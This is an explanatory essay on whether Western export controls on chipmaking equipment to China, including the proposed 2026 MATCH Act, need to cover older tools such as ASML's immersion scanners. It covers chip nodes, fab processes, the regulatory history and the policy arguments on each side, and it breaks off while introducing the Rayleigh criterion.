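# Does keeping China from making advanced chips require restricting older chipmaking equipment?

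## Chip generations, chipmaking tools and the rules on selling them to China

Governments use export controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment to decide who may buy the machines that make computer chips. Most of the machines that China cannot yet build come from the United States (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), the Netherlands (ASML) and Japan (Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon and Screen). All three countries now restrict sales to China, chiefly to limit its production of advanced chips, which train and run AI systems and have military uses. The Chinese companies at issue include the contract chipmakers SMIC (the country's largest) and Hua Hong, the memory chipmakers YMTC and CXMT, and Huawei, which designs advanced processors and has relied on SMIC to manufacture them.

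All three governments block exports of the newest machines to China. Chinese companies buy older machines in large numbers, mostly to make ordinary chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. This trade is worth a great deal to the sellers. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Chinese customers account for about one-fifth of ASML's net revenue. It is unresolved whether the older machines also sustain China's advanced chip production. The question matters in Washington and The Hague in December 2026 because Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would extend the restrictions to some of these machines.

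### What a node is

A node is a generation of chip manufacturing. The industry names each node with a length in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), and newer nodes have smaller numbers. For example, 28 nm came before 14 nm, and 14 nm before 7 nm. Until the 1990s the number roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current on and off. It no longer matches any measured feature. In the first 7 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, neighbouring gates are about 57 nm apart and the finest wires about 40 nm apart. A smaller number still means that more transistors fit into the same area, and each calculation usually uses less power.

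US rules count a logic chip, such as a processor, as advanced if it is made at the 16/14 nm node or a smaller one, or if its transistors are non-planar. Non-planar transistors stand up from the silicon surface as fins or stacked sheets instead of lying flat in it. Most manufacturers adopted fins at about 16/14 nm, so the two tests usually give the same result. The shape test is harder to evade, because a laboratory can see fins under an electron microscope whatever the company calls its process.

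Memory chips have separate thresholds. NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, counts as advanced at 128 layers or more. For DRAM, a computer's working memory, the US set the threshold in 2022 at a half-pitch (half the distance between repeating lines) of 18 nm. In December 2024 it switched to measures of cell size and density. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI accelerators need beside the processor, is a stack of DRAM chips.

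Logic chips at 28 nm and older are called mature, or legacy, chips, though the business is not shrinking. Mainland China had 31% of mature chip manufacturing in 2023, second to Taiwan's 44%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Fortune (2024).

### How a fab builds a chip

A fab starts with a polished silicon disc called a wafer, which measures 300 mm across in modern factories and 200 mm in many older ones. It forms transistors in the wafer's surface, then adds levels of metal wiring on top, often ten or more. Each layer goes through much the same steps. A deposition tool lays down a thin film, and a coating machine spreads a light-sensitive liquid, photoresist, over it. A lithography scanner then shines light through a mask carrying that layer's pattern. Developer washes away part of the resist, an etch tool removes the film where the resist is gone, and a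 cleaning tool clears off what remains. A 28 nm chip needs about forty to fifty masks. A 7 nm chip needs roughly eighty if its maker has no EUV scanner, and making it then takes more than a thousand steps over several months.

Lithography gets most of the attention in this dispute because it limits how fine the pattern can be, and that limit depends mostly on the wavelength of the light. The oldest scanners still in wide use work at 365 nm, while later models use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 248 nm or 193 nm. Immersion scanners also use 193 nm light but pass it through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. EUV scanners use 13.5 nm light. Only ASML makes them, and it has never sold one to China. Fabs without EUV can still print features finer than one immersion exposure allows by multi-patterning, which builds up a single layer through several exposures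 or through added deposition and etching steps.

Buyers judge a scanner by its overlay as well as its resolution. Overlay is how accurately the machine places one layer on top of the previous one. An error of a few nanometres does little harm when wires are wide, but it can ruin a chip when a fab makes one layer from several exposures. Officials have therefore used overlay to separate permitted immersion scanners from forbidden ones.

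Etch tools mostly use plasma, an electrically charged gas. Very deep, narrow holes, such as those through the layers of a flash memory chip, are hard to etch. Cryogenic etch tools chill the wafer far below freezing, which helps the plasma cut these holes quickly and with straight walls. Other etch tools cut the holes for through-silicon vias, the vertical metal connections that join the chips in an HBM stack.

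Some deposition tools grow films from reacting gases, others knock metal atoms off a target so that they settle on the wafer, and the most precise add material one atomic layer at a time. Some manufacturers use cobalt instead of tungsten or copper for the smallest contacts and wires, which requires deposition equipment suited to cobalt. Ion implanters fire atoms such as boron or phosphorus into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Cleaning tools work between nearly all of these steps, because a particle too small to damage an old chip can break a wire on a new one.

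Inspection and measurement tools find defects, check line widths and measure overlay without altering the wafer. Engineers use the results to correct the other machines. Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, depends heavily on these tools, because a fab with every other tool the process requires can still make mostly scrap if it can't locate the source of its errors.

### Three meanings of "legacy equipment"

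Politicians and companies apply the term "legacy equipment" to at least three groups of machines without distinguishing between them, and a claim that is true of one group can be false of another.

The machines most often in dispute are older immersion scanners that fall outside the country-wide ban, chiefly ASML's NXT:1980i. "Older" refers to their place in ASML's catalogue. The NXT:1980i handles 300 mm wafers, and it uses the same wavelength and the same layer of water under the lens as the models that ASML may not sell to China. The legal distinction is based on overlay. The ban covers scanners with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less, and the NXT:1980i's is about 1.6 nm.

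A much larger group of tools is node-agnostic, meaning they can be used to make both mature and advanced chips. A cleaning machine or an ion implanter for 300 mm wafers can go into a 28 nm or a 7 nm production line. So can a 248 nm scanner, because even the most advanced chips have coarse layers that don't need anything better. A seller can therefore truthfully describe such a machine as equipment for mature chips even if the buyer plans to use it for advanced ones.

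Mature-only tools cannot work in an advanced production line. The clearest examples are machines for 200 mm wafers, because advanced lines use 300 mm wafers, which these machines can't process without being rebuilt. These tools make power chips, sensors and simple controllers. The term "legacy equipment" also covers other tools, and most of the disagreement is about those.

### The rules from 2019 to 2025

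The first restriction came in 2019, when the Dutch government, after pressure from the first Trump administration, let ASML's licence to export an EUV scanner to SMIC expire. It had approved the export in 2018, and SMIC had already ordered the scanner. The government needed no new law, since EUV scanners were already on the international list of goods with both civilian and military uses for which the Netherlands requires a licence.

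In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which companies may not send American goods without a licence. Commerce said it would by default refuse licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and would judge other applications case by case. An EUV scanner is plausibly unique to such chips, but hardly any of the tools that work across chip generations are, so applications for most of the equipment in an advanced production line could still be judged case by case.

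The rules of 7 October 2022 were much broader. The Commerce Department restricted exports of a short list of tools, most of them for deposition, to anywhere in China. It also forbade companies to send any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, to a fab in China if they knew the fab made advanced chips. US citizens, residents and companies now needed a licence to support production at such fabs, including by installing or repairing machines. Within days, American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from several Chinese sites.

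Only the United States had adopted these measures, so for some months Dutch and Japanese competitors could still sell what US companies could not. The two governments then introduced similar but narrower controls. Japan added 23 types of tool to its control list in July 2023, including equipment for cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching. From September 2023, the Netherlands required licences to export ASML's immersion scanners from the NXT:2000i upward and certain deposition tools. Neither government's rules name China. Both governments require licences for exports to a wide range of countries and decide which exports to refuse when they review the applications.

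In October 2023 the US went further than the Dutch on scanners. It lengthened its own list of tools and claimed jurisdiction over ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i if they contained any American parts and were bound for an advanced fab in China. The Dutch government then controlled exports of ASML's newer immersion scanners, while the US controlled exports of these older ones. That split ended in September 2024, when the Dutch government brought both older models under its own licensing. It still allows their export to Chinese fabs that make only mature chips. In April 2025 the Dutch government added some measuring and inspection equipment to its list.

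The last of the three large US packages came in December 2024. Commerce added 24 types of tool to its export controls and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers. It also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. To control foreign-made equipment, it relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that other countries make with American technology. A Malaysian or South Korean factory would need a US licence to send certain tools to China. Commerce exempted the Netherlands and Japan, expecting them to run comparable controls of their own.

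As a result, the rules on selling a tool to China depend on what the tool can do, who buys it and where the seller is. The table sets out these rules, which the MATCH Act would change.

| Tool group | Buyers in China that the rules shut out | Origin of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | All | Dutch licensing, since 2019 |
| Newer immersion scanners (NXT:2000i and later) | All | Dutch licensing, since September 2023 |
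| Etch, deposition, inspection and other tools on the control lists | All, with gaps where the three lists differ | US, Dutch and Japanese lists |
| Older immersion scanners (NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i) | Advanced fabs and certain named companies | US rule of October 2023; Dutch licensing since September 2024 |
| Node-agnostic tools from US companies | Advanced fabs and named companies | US rules of October 2022; Entity List |
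| Node-agnostic tools from Dutch and Japanese companies | Almost none | No general rule |
| Mature-only tools | None, though US sellers need a licence to supply companies on the Entity List | Entity List |

Suppose a Chinese fab that makes 7 nm chips wants another ordinary cleaning tool. An American company that knows what the fab makes is not allowed to sell it one. A Japanese company is, if the tool is not on Japan's list, because Japan and the Netherlands restrict particular machines and don't generally prohibit supplying advanced fabs. American toolmakers complain that they lose the sale and the fab gets its equipment anyway. The second problem matters more to anyone who wants to slow the fab down.

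The rules on servicing are split in a similar way. US engineers may not maintain machines at advanced fabs in China, but ASML's engineers still service scanners there, although the company needs Dutch licences for some spare parts and software. Washington has tried for years to change this by persuasion. Fortune reported in April 2024 that US officials were pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing equipment it had already sold, and had reportedly asked Japan the previous month to widen its own restrictions. Lithography machines need constant maintenance, so a halt to servicing would also affect tools that have already been delivered, which export bans can no longer block.

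### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give allies a fixed period to bring their rules into line with American ones, instead of relying on persuasion. After that, the US would apply its own rules to their companies. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the bill in April 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The House version is H.R. 8170.

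The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) combined two kinds of restriction. The first was a country-wide control on a set of tools that included every immersion scanner, all cryogenic etch equipment, all cobalt deposition equipment, and the deposition and etch tools for through-silicon vias, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". It would have treated older and newer immersion scanners alike. The second was entity-based and covered far more goods. It would have barred anyone from supplying a "covered facility" with any tool or component within reach of US law, or from servicing one there. Covered facilities included any Chinese fab making advanced chips and any plant that SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker owned or had ever owned, so even a 200 mm line at Hua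 Hong would have lost its foreign suppliers.

The bill named some tools and directed officials to add any other equipment that no "country of concern" makes in high volume and to the standard of the market leader. This criterion depends on whether China has a substitute, not on whether advanced chip production needs the tool. Read literally, it could cover a tool used only for mature chips if Chinese companies don't make that tool well.

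The bill reaches foreign companies by defining broadly what falls under US law. It covers a foreign-made machine that contains any amount of controlled American content or is the direct product of American technology. It also covers a machine containing a chip that was presumably designed or produced with American software or equipment, which would describe almost any modern machine. ASML has a more tangible US connection as well, since its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for DUV scanners.

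On 20 April Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, offered a milder text in committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It replaced the blanket bans on cryogenic etch, cobalt and through-silicon-via equipment with references to entries in the US control list, which define tools by performance. A cryogenic etch tool would come under the country-wide control only if it met one of those entries, the US or an ally already refused it to China, or officials found that China had no equivalent.

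The substitute treats immersion scanners differently. It includes equipment that meets entry 3B993.f.1, which describes lithography tools, but tells officials to ignore one of the entry's parameters, which appears to be the limit on overlay. If so, older immersion scanners remain under the country-wide control even though the drafters removed the explicit reference to "all deep ultraviolet immersion" machines.

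The revised text also softened several other provisions. Allies would have 240 days to act, up from 150, though the possible extension shrank from 90 days to 60. Officials would apply a presumption of refusal to export licences, whereas the first text required them to refuse. Servicing at the restricted fabs would need a licence, but officials would no longer have to deny every such licence. The revised text no longer named Hua Hong and Huawei, so the entity-based control would cover only those of their plants that made advanced chips or chipmaking tools. It would still cover all SMIC, YMTC and CXMT plants that US rules already restricted at the start of 2026, whatever they produce.

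Under the substitute, officials from Commerce and the State Department, working with the Departments of Energy and Defense, would draw up the lists of tools and fabs within 90 days of enactment. They would negotiate with the allies from the first day and report to Congress by day 120. By day 240 they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted controls with the same practical effect, or name those that had not. For the countries they named, Commerce would extend US controls to the finished tools, or restrict what foreign companies may do with the American components inside them. Commerce could lift these controls once a country complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its rules.

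Under a short clause near the end of the substitute, nothing in the act directs officials to impose controls on US companies if allied controls do not have the same practical effect. The clause offers reassurance to American companies such as Lam Research, which are aggrieved at having spent four years under stricter rules than their Japanese rivals.

All these versions would exempt existing fabs in China owned by companies from outside the countries of concern, for as long as the fabs remain foreign-owned. This protects the large memory plants of South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, as well as TSMC's factory in Nanjing. Under every version, the act would expire five years after enactment.

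In June Baumgartner proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated legislation because Congress passes it nearly every year. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), kept the 240 days and followed the April substitute closely, but added a requirement to consult allies when drawing up the lists. Beijing had protested the effort by mid-July, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described a move to put three export-control measures on China into the bill. The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran.

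On the morning of 8 December, IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had warned that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. Later that day the House and the Senate released separate drafts of the 2027 defence bill, and both included the act. Its main terms are identical in the two drafts, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a report by Politico. Both drafts return the deadline for allies to 150 days and, like the April substitute, require a licence for servicing equipment at Chinese chip factories. They also keep the exemption for foreign-owned fabs and the five-year expiry.

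The first reports are less clear about which tools the December text covers. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said the text was softer than the original but would still block exports of several critical advanced tools that China can buy today. In the same report, Baumgartner spoke of keeping the world's "most advanced" chipmaking equipment out of China, while the Associated Press wrote that the act would target older machines. Both descriptions can fit an older immersion scanner, which is several models behind the newest in ASML's catalogue but among the most capable lithography machines that a Chinese fab can still order.

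The Dutch government opposes the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington on 9 December for two days of meetings with officials and lawmakers. Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and, given existing rules and agreements, unnecessary. He has also objected that Europeans must decide their own economic future. The European Commission takes a similar view of how allies should settle such matters. The research firm Morningstar, cited by ABC News, estimates that the bill could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China, or 15% to 21% of its total sales in 2025, but says ASML could probably sell most of those machines elsewhere.

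On 9 December the defence bill was still awaiting a vote, which Stan and the Associated Press expected as early as that week. If the December text did not change and the president signed the bill before the end of the month, the allies' 150-day period would end in May 2027.

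## The argument that older tools can be left alone, and the reply that tools are interchangeable

Prime Minister Jetten's complaint that existing rules make the MATCH Act unnecessary is older than the bill. American commentators were saying much the same in 2022, when Washington first considered restricting tools behind the newest generation. The reasoning has four premises:

1. Making an advanced chip requires every step of the process, so it is enough to deny China one tool that it cannot replace.
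2. China already cannot buy EUV scanners or the best immersion scanners.
3. Older tools cannot make up for these at a useful cost and scale.
4. Older tools have more suppliers, so bans on them leak and mainly hurt the companies that obey them.

If all four premises are true, restricting older tools gains nothing and costs the sellers a lot. But few people have defended all of them, and some who accept one premise reject the conclusion.

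### Who holds the premises

An early version of the first premise appears in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Saif Khan reasoned that Chinese companies without scanners for a given node would not buy the other machines for the same production line. But he wanted the Netherlands and Japan to restrict all of the older immersion scanners as well as EUV scanners, because he counted both among China's most important chokepoints. A government that accepts the premise still has to determine which tool is irreplaceable.

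Ansgar Baums, in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), argues against the idea of a chokepoint itself. He says its advocates never defined the term clearly and governments adopted the idea without testing it. He also says managers in the industry expect competitors to find another way of doing the same job, so no chokepoint lasts long. If he is right, his objection also applies to people who think the EUV ban is enough, since they too rely on China failing to replace one machine.

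Hardly anyone disputes that the ban on the best scanners has held China back. A 2022 commentary in the online magazine ChinaFile made this its main point. It took the recent news that SMIC was making 7 nm chips as a sign that the controls were working, because SMIC had resorted to inferior methods for lack of EUV. China could then still buy every immersion model, and the rules have tightened since. Even people who want much stricter controls agree about the effect. In *Protecting the Foundation*, written testimony to a House subcommittee, former National Security Council official McGuire (2025) said that China's best logic manufacturing had gone from two generations behind the leaders in 2019 to three.

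The disagreement is sharper over what China can do with the tools it already has. According to ChinaFile, SMIC's 7 nm breakthrough might well be its last. *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein (2026), is the newest defence of leaving some immersion scanners on sale. The engineer expects the chips China makes with its present scanners to become obsolete and concludes that Washington has no reason to hurry, but concedes that Chinese fabs kept making advanced chips with the Western machines they could still buy.

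Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, in the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), want those machines banned but accept much of the argument about cost. They cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process is 40–50% more expensive than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. They reply that SMIC and Huawei have been willing to pay. A company with state support and no other source of processors may keep using a process in which four out of five chips fail, even though an ordinary manufacturer would abandon it.

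What counts as "useful" therefore depends on the goal of the controls. The Substack essay *The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China*, written no earlier than October 2020, set the goal of keeping China about two generations, or two to four years, behind. That goal is compatible with China making modest numbers of expensive 7 nm chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, dropped that goal and said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. McGuire describes the resulting policy as an attempt to stop China from making any advanced chips at all. By that standard, every working 7 nm processor from SMIC is a failure of the controls, whatever it cost to make.

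The premise about suppliers has the longest record. In 2015 the Commerce Department found that plasma etch equipment it was controlling was already available from foreign makers, particularly in China, and concluded that it should lift the control. In 2018 Lam Research told the department that it had foreign competitors for all of its technologies, and attached a list of them. The Substack essay recounts both episodes. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, said in February 2024 that more companies can make older generations of tools, so controls on them are harder to enforce and might hurt Western firms without holding China back. Export Compliance Daily's *Experts Discuss Challenges of Controlling Mature Chips* reports his remarks.

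This argument is strong for etching and cleaning tools but weak for immersion scanners. ASML ships about 90% of those scanners, by Fedasiuk and Torres' count, and the only other maker is Nikon, in Japan. Even the Substack essay, which otherwise argues for narrow controls, lists immersion lithography among the chokepoints. If the Dutch and Japanese governments both enforced a ban, China would have no foreign seller.

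Restrictions would still hurt the companies that sell the tools. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. In 2022, ChinaFile cited estimates that a ban on tools for nodes below 14 nm could affect 25–30% of the American toolmaker Applied Materials' sales, and warned that lower sales would mean less research. That fear looks exaggerated in hindsight. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that American toolmakers' first two years under the October 2022 controls were among their best ever. But this was in large part because Chinese customers bought heavily in anticipation of tighter rules, so those years are weaker evidence of how the companies would fare if China stopped buying.

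### Why a machine for mature chips can still matter

The reply to all this is that tools are interchangeable, and it combines a claim about machines with a claim about buyers.

The technical claim is that one machine can make both older and advanced chips. *Export Control Loopholes* (Ball 2025), testimony to the same House subcommittee, gives the standard example of an immersion scanner, which can make 28 nm chips or, with repeated exposures, 7 nm chips. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, added that China depends on ASML's immersion scanners for every AI processor Huawei makes in China and for all of its high-bandwidth memory. TrendForce (2025) reported that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considered China's access to older immersion scanners a greater risk than its prototype EUV machine.

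Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that regulators should judge a scanner by what it can produce and ignore the node that the buyer declares. They would define the restricted machines by wavelength, lens aperture, overlay and the use of immersion. Officials would then not have to prove what an exporter knew about a customer's plans. But sellers would have an incentive to design around performance limits. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked the State Department to close what he called a major loophole, after reports that ASML planned to start shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year (the committee's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes*, 2026).

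The argument about administering the controls is that a tool sold to one Chinese fab can serve another. Patel and colleagues argue that governments should treat all fabs in China as "fungible" and assume that nobody can control a machine's use once it is in the country. Their best-known example is a pair of SMIC buildings, one on the Entity List and one not, that share an overhead track, so wafers can move between them while the machines stay in place. A company can also benefit from a new scanner without misusing it, by using it for mature chips and freeing an existing scanner for advanced ones.

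Opinion on this has shifted. In 2021 Khan rated the risk of diversion as low. He knew of no precedent in China, and chipmaking tools fill rooms, break easily and usually need the manufacturer's engineers to install them. As a precaution he suggested inspections, or refusing licences to any company that owned an advanced fab until it sold the fab. By October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* had concluded that restrictions on named companies affect those companies but don't sufficiently prevent China from advancing, partly because buyers disguise who they are. McGuire also favours country-wide controls, arguing that officials cannot update a list of names as fast as China builds fabs and sets up subsidiaries. US government auditors reported in 2008, before the current rules, that controls aimed at particular end users in China were ineffective.

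The reply needs both claims, because a country-wide ban on an older tool makes sense as a way to limit advanced production only if the tool can do advanced work and the seller can't tell where it will end up doing it. If a scanner could make 7 nm chips but always stayed where ASML installed it and did only the work its buyer had declared, the current Dutch policy of licensing sales to mature fabs would be safe. If older machines moved freely between fabs but were no use for making advanced chips, moving them wouldn't increase advanced production.

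### Three positions on what to restrict

People who agree on the facts can still draw the line in different places, because they apply different tests to a tool.

The narrow position restricts only tools that are exclusive to advanced production. ChinaFile's commentary takes this position, calling for a "small yard, high fence" around the most advanced technology. So does the Substack essay, which would restrict select equipment for select firms, and only together with allies. Commerce adopted this position in 2020 with its "uniquely required" rule for SMIC. It costs sellers the least, but it leaves out every tool that works for both older and advanced chips, no matter how much an advanced fab needs it.

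The chokepoint position would also restrict tools for which China cannot make a substitute, including older immersion scanners. The MATCH Act's sponsors describe its targets this way in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026). The original Senate text, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), supplies the clear definition that Baums found missing two years earlier. Its test is whether China makes a tool in high volume and to the market leader's standard. High volume means enough to meet 75% of current demand from China and the other countries of concern. A Chinese tool meets the standard if a maker of advanced chips based elsewhere would be at least as happy to use it for mass production as the market leader's tool.

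Both thresholds are high. The 75% refers to demand from all fabs, so a Chinese toolmaker that could equip every advanced fab in China, but only half of all fabs there, would not meet it. The comparison with the market leader is based on what a company like TSMC would choose, but SMIC may settle for much less. A tool could therefore count as a chokepoint under the bill even if China's advanced fabs could manage without importing it.

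Lobbying has also influenced where lawmakers draw the line. In 2024, only Lam Research and Tokyo Electron made the cryogenic etch tools needed for advanced flash memory, and Patel and colleagues saw no viable Chinese competitor. But the April substitute treated those tools more leniently because allies and industry objected, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026).

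The broad position is to restrict every tool that can handle 300 mm wafers. The House Select Committee on the CCP recommended this in October 2025, together with a ban on all remaining chokepoint tools. The only test is whether an advanced fab could use the machine. All advanced production takes place on 300 mm wafers, so the rule would leave no gap for a buyer to exploit, and customs officers could apply it without knowing anything about overlay. McGuire acknowledges that it would also stop sales to most fabs that make chips at 90 nm and below. He offered the subcommittee both this rule and a chokepoint rule, which would extend existing US controls on tools in two control-list entries, 3B993 and 3B994, to all of China.

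Khan set out an early form of this choice in 2021. Option 1A would control only lithography, meaning EUV and immersion scanners. He liked its simplicity, since lithography is more closely tied to particular nodes than most equipment is, and only the Netherlands and Japan would have to cooperate with the United States. If the Dutch refused, option 1B would have the United States, Japan and other partners restrict chokepoints outside lithography, such as atomic layer etching tools, advanced ion implanters and inspection equipment. He expected this to be more complicated and to work for a shorter time, since China's toolmakers had better prospects in those fields. Option 1C combined the two as insurance, because a country that lacked only scanners could put all its subsidies into scanners and import everything else.

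None of the three is the narrow position, since even option 1A includes the older immersion scanners, and none reaches as far as a ban on all 300 mm tools. Khan also attached two conditions. Every producing country had to take part, and governments should control a tool only if China couldn't make it. His comparison of possible thresholds shows why the immersion scanner causes so much more difficulty than EUV:

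| Nodes covered | Equipment that marks the threshold | Projected Chinese equipment market within it, 2021 | Khan's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | Immersion scanners, which most fabs use here | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective in the near term |
| 28 nm and below | Immersion scanners, which fabs need here | $7.5 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
| 16 nm and below | Tools for non-planar transistors | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
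| 5 nm and below | EUV scanners | None | Highly effective in the long term, but perhaps too limited |

Chipmakers need immersion scanners starting at 28 nm, a generation before the 16/14 nm threshold in US rules, so banning the scanners completely would also stop China from adding capacity for some mature chips. By Khan's figures, the difference between a 28 nm threshold and a 16/14 nm threshold was worth more than $6 billion a year to equipment makers.

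Some opponents of a country-wide scanner ban dispute none of this. Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter, in *New Momentum, Old Problems* (2026), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, point out that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML, so a cut-off during a worldwide memory shortage would raise costs for American and European buyers. They also expect China to retaliate against Europe, and warn that the United States loses leverage whenever it stops selling something China needs. The Dutch government objects to the bill's reach over a Dutch company, which it considers unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). @lithos_graphein opposes the ban partly because the older scanners are so valuable. If ASML had to abandon its machines in China, local toolmakers could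 take them apart and learn from them. These are reasons to think a ban unwise, but they don't support the claim that it is unnecessary, and the last one rather undercuts that claim.

### "Used in" is not the same as "limiting"

The fact that advanced fabs use a given tool doesn't establish that they would make fewer chips if nobody sold them another one, yet much of the argument for wider controls starts from that fact.

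A fab can finish only as many wafers as its most limited type of tool can support. Each type's monthly capacity is the number of machines times the wafer passes one machine can complete in a month, divided by the passes each finished wafer needs. If a fab's immersion scanners can manage 600,000 exposures a month and each wafer needs 30, they can support 20,000 wafers. If its cleaning machines can manage 4.5 million passes a month and each wafer needs 150, they can support 30,000. The fab uses both tools constantly, but only the scanners limit its output. A ban on new scanners would hold it at 20,000 wafers a month, while a ban on new cleaning machines would have no effect until output had grown by half.

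Substitutes weaken a ban further. If a Chinese company sells a cleaning machine that works half as fast, the fab can buy two and make as many chips as before, though it spends more money and uses more floor space. Stockpiles also weaken a ban for as long as they last. This reasoning doesn't apply to inspection tools, because losing them mostly lowers the yield rather than the number of wafers the fab can process.

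If any immersion scanner in a mature fab could be making 7 nm chips, as the reply holds, then all those already in China are a reserve for advanced production. @lithos_graphein puts the number in operation there at about 350. Fedasiuk and Torres themselves write that the existing fleet would almost certainly be able to print the 1.6 million logic dies (individual chips cut from a wafer) that Huawei was aiming for in 2026. On that estimate, China did not need another scanner to meet the target, and a ban on sales would limit production only once China wanted more chips than the fleet could print or the machines wore out. This is presumably why Fedasiuk and Torres also want to end servicing, which the scanners need about every six months.

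The step that limits output may also lie outside the logic fab. Fedasiuk and Torres name three bottlenecks for Chinese AI accelerators: making the logic chips, making the memory, and packaging the two together. If memory runs out first, extra scanners in a logic fab won't increase the number of finished accelerators. But a shortage of the same scanners might still limit output in a memory fab, since DRAM production needs them too. So whether a given tool limits production can vary between factories and from year to year, as China builds up one step and falls behind in another.

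### Limiting China's share of the mature-chip market

Some supporters of wider controls also want to stop China from dominating the market for mature chips. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Stewart (2025) called American reliance on foreign-made chips, including mature ones from China, a primary threat to national and economic security. McGuire cites figures that put China's share of mature chip production at 34% in 2023, somewhat above TrendForce's 31%, and a projected 47% by 2027. The US share is 4%. He thinks only equipment restrictions can stall that growth, and he counts this effect among the advantages of the 300 mm rule. The House Select Committee's recommendation also covers tools for "foundational" chips, which it defines as nodes above 16/14 nm and up to 40 nm.

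The worry is reasonable. Shortages of cheap chips halted car production during the COVID pandemic, and Ball points to China's restrictions on rare earths as a sign of how it might use such a position. But he presents this as a separate question for Congress to decide, which seems right. Proof that SMIC makes 7 nm processors on an NXT:1980i would have no bearing on whether the West should stop China from making microcontrollers for washing machines. The relevant tools also differ, since the aim of limiting China's production of cheap chips could justify restricting 200 mm equipment as well.

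Governments also have other instruments for this purpose. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Are ‘Messier Option’ to Address Legacy Chip Concerns, Researchers Say* covers a May 2024 report by the consultancy Rhodium Group, whose researchers thought tariffs and anti-dumping duties more likely than export controls, partly because allies would be slow to follow. Tariffs can protect American and European chipmakers from cheap imports, but they don't stop China from making processors for its own use. Patel and colleagues want much tighter controls on advanced production but thought it too late to control older processes, because China had already built large capacity and its own toolmakers could supply the equipment for them. Anyone who justifies a ban on all 300 mm tools by the danger of Chinese AI chips therefore needs a further argument for the part of the ban that affects only mature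 production.

### What would test the premises

Past supply cuts are the best test of whether denying one irreplaceable tool is enough. It would support that claim if a fab stopped expanding after losing a single type of machine, and count against it if the fab managed without the machine. Laboratories can check how far the existing bans have held China back by buying Chinese chips and cutting them open. It is harder to establish whether older tools are good enough at a useful scale. A single chip shows only that a process exists, so the evidence has to include yields, volumes and the scanner hours each wafer takes.

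The claim that older tools have many suppliers needs checking for each type of tool on advanced production lines, because a Chinese machine that works at 28 nm may fail at 7 nm. Process engineers can identify which machines work for both mature and advanced chips. Delivery records and the machines' later locations would show whether tools sold to mature fabs end up serving advanced ones. Researchers could test whether a tool limits output by looking for idle machines. For example, if China's advanced fabs had spare scanners and still could not fill their orders, something other than scanners would be in short supply.

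## What each kind of tool contributes to an advanced chip

Optics settles part of the question of what an older scanner can do. The finest pattern a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML, in *CD = k1 • λ / NA*, uses to explain its machines:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

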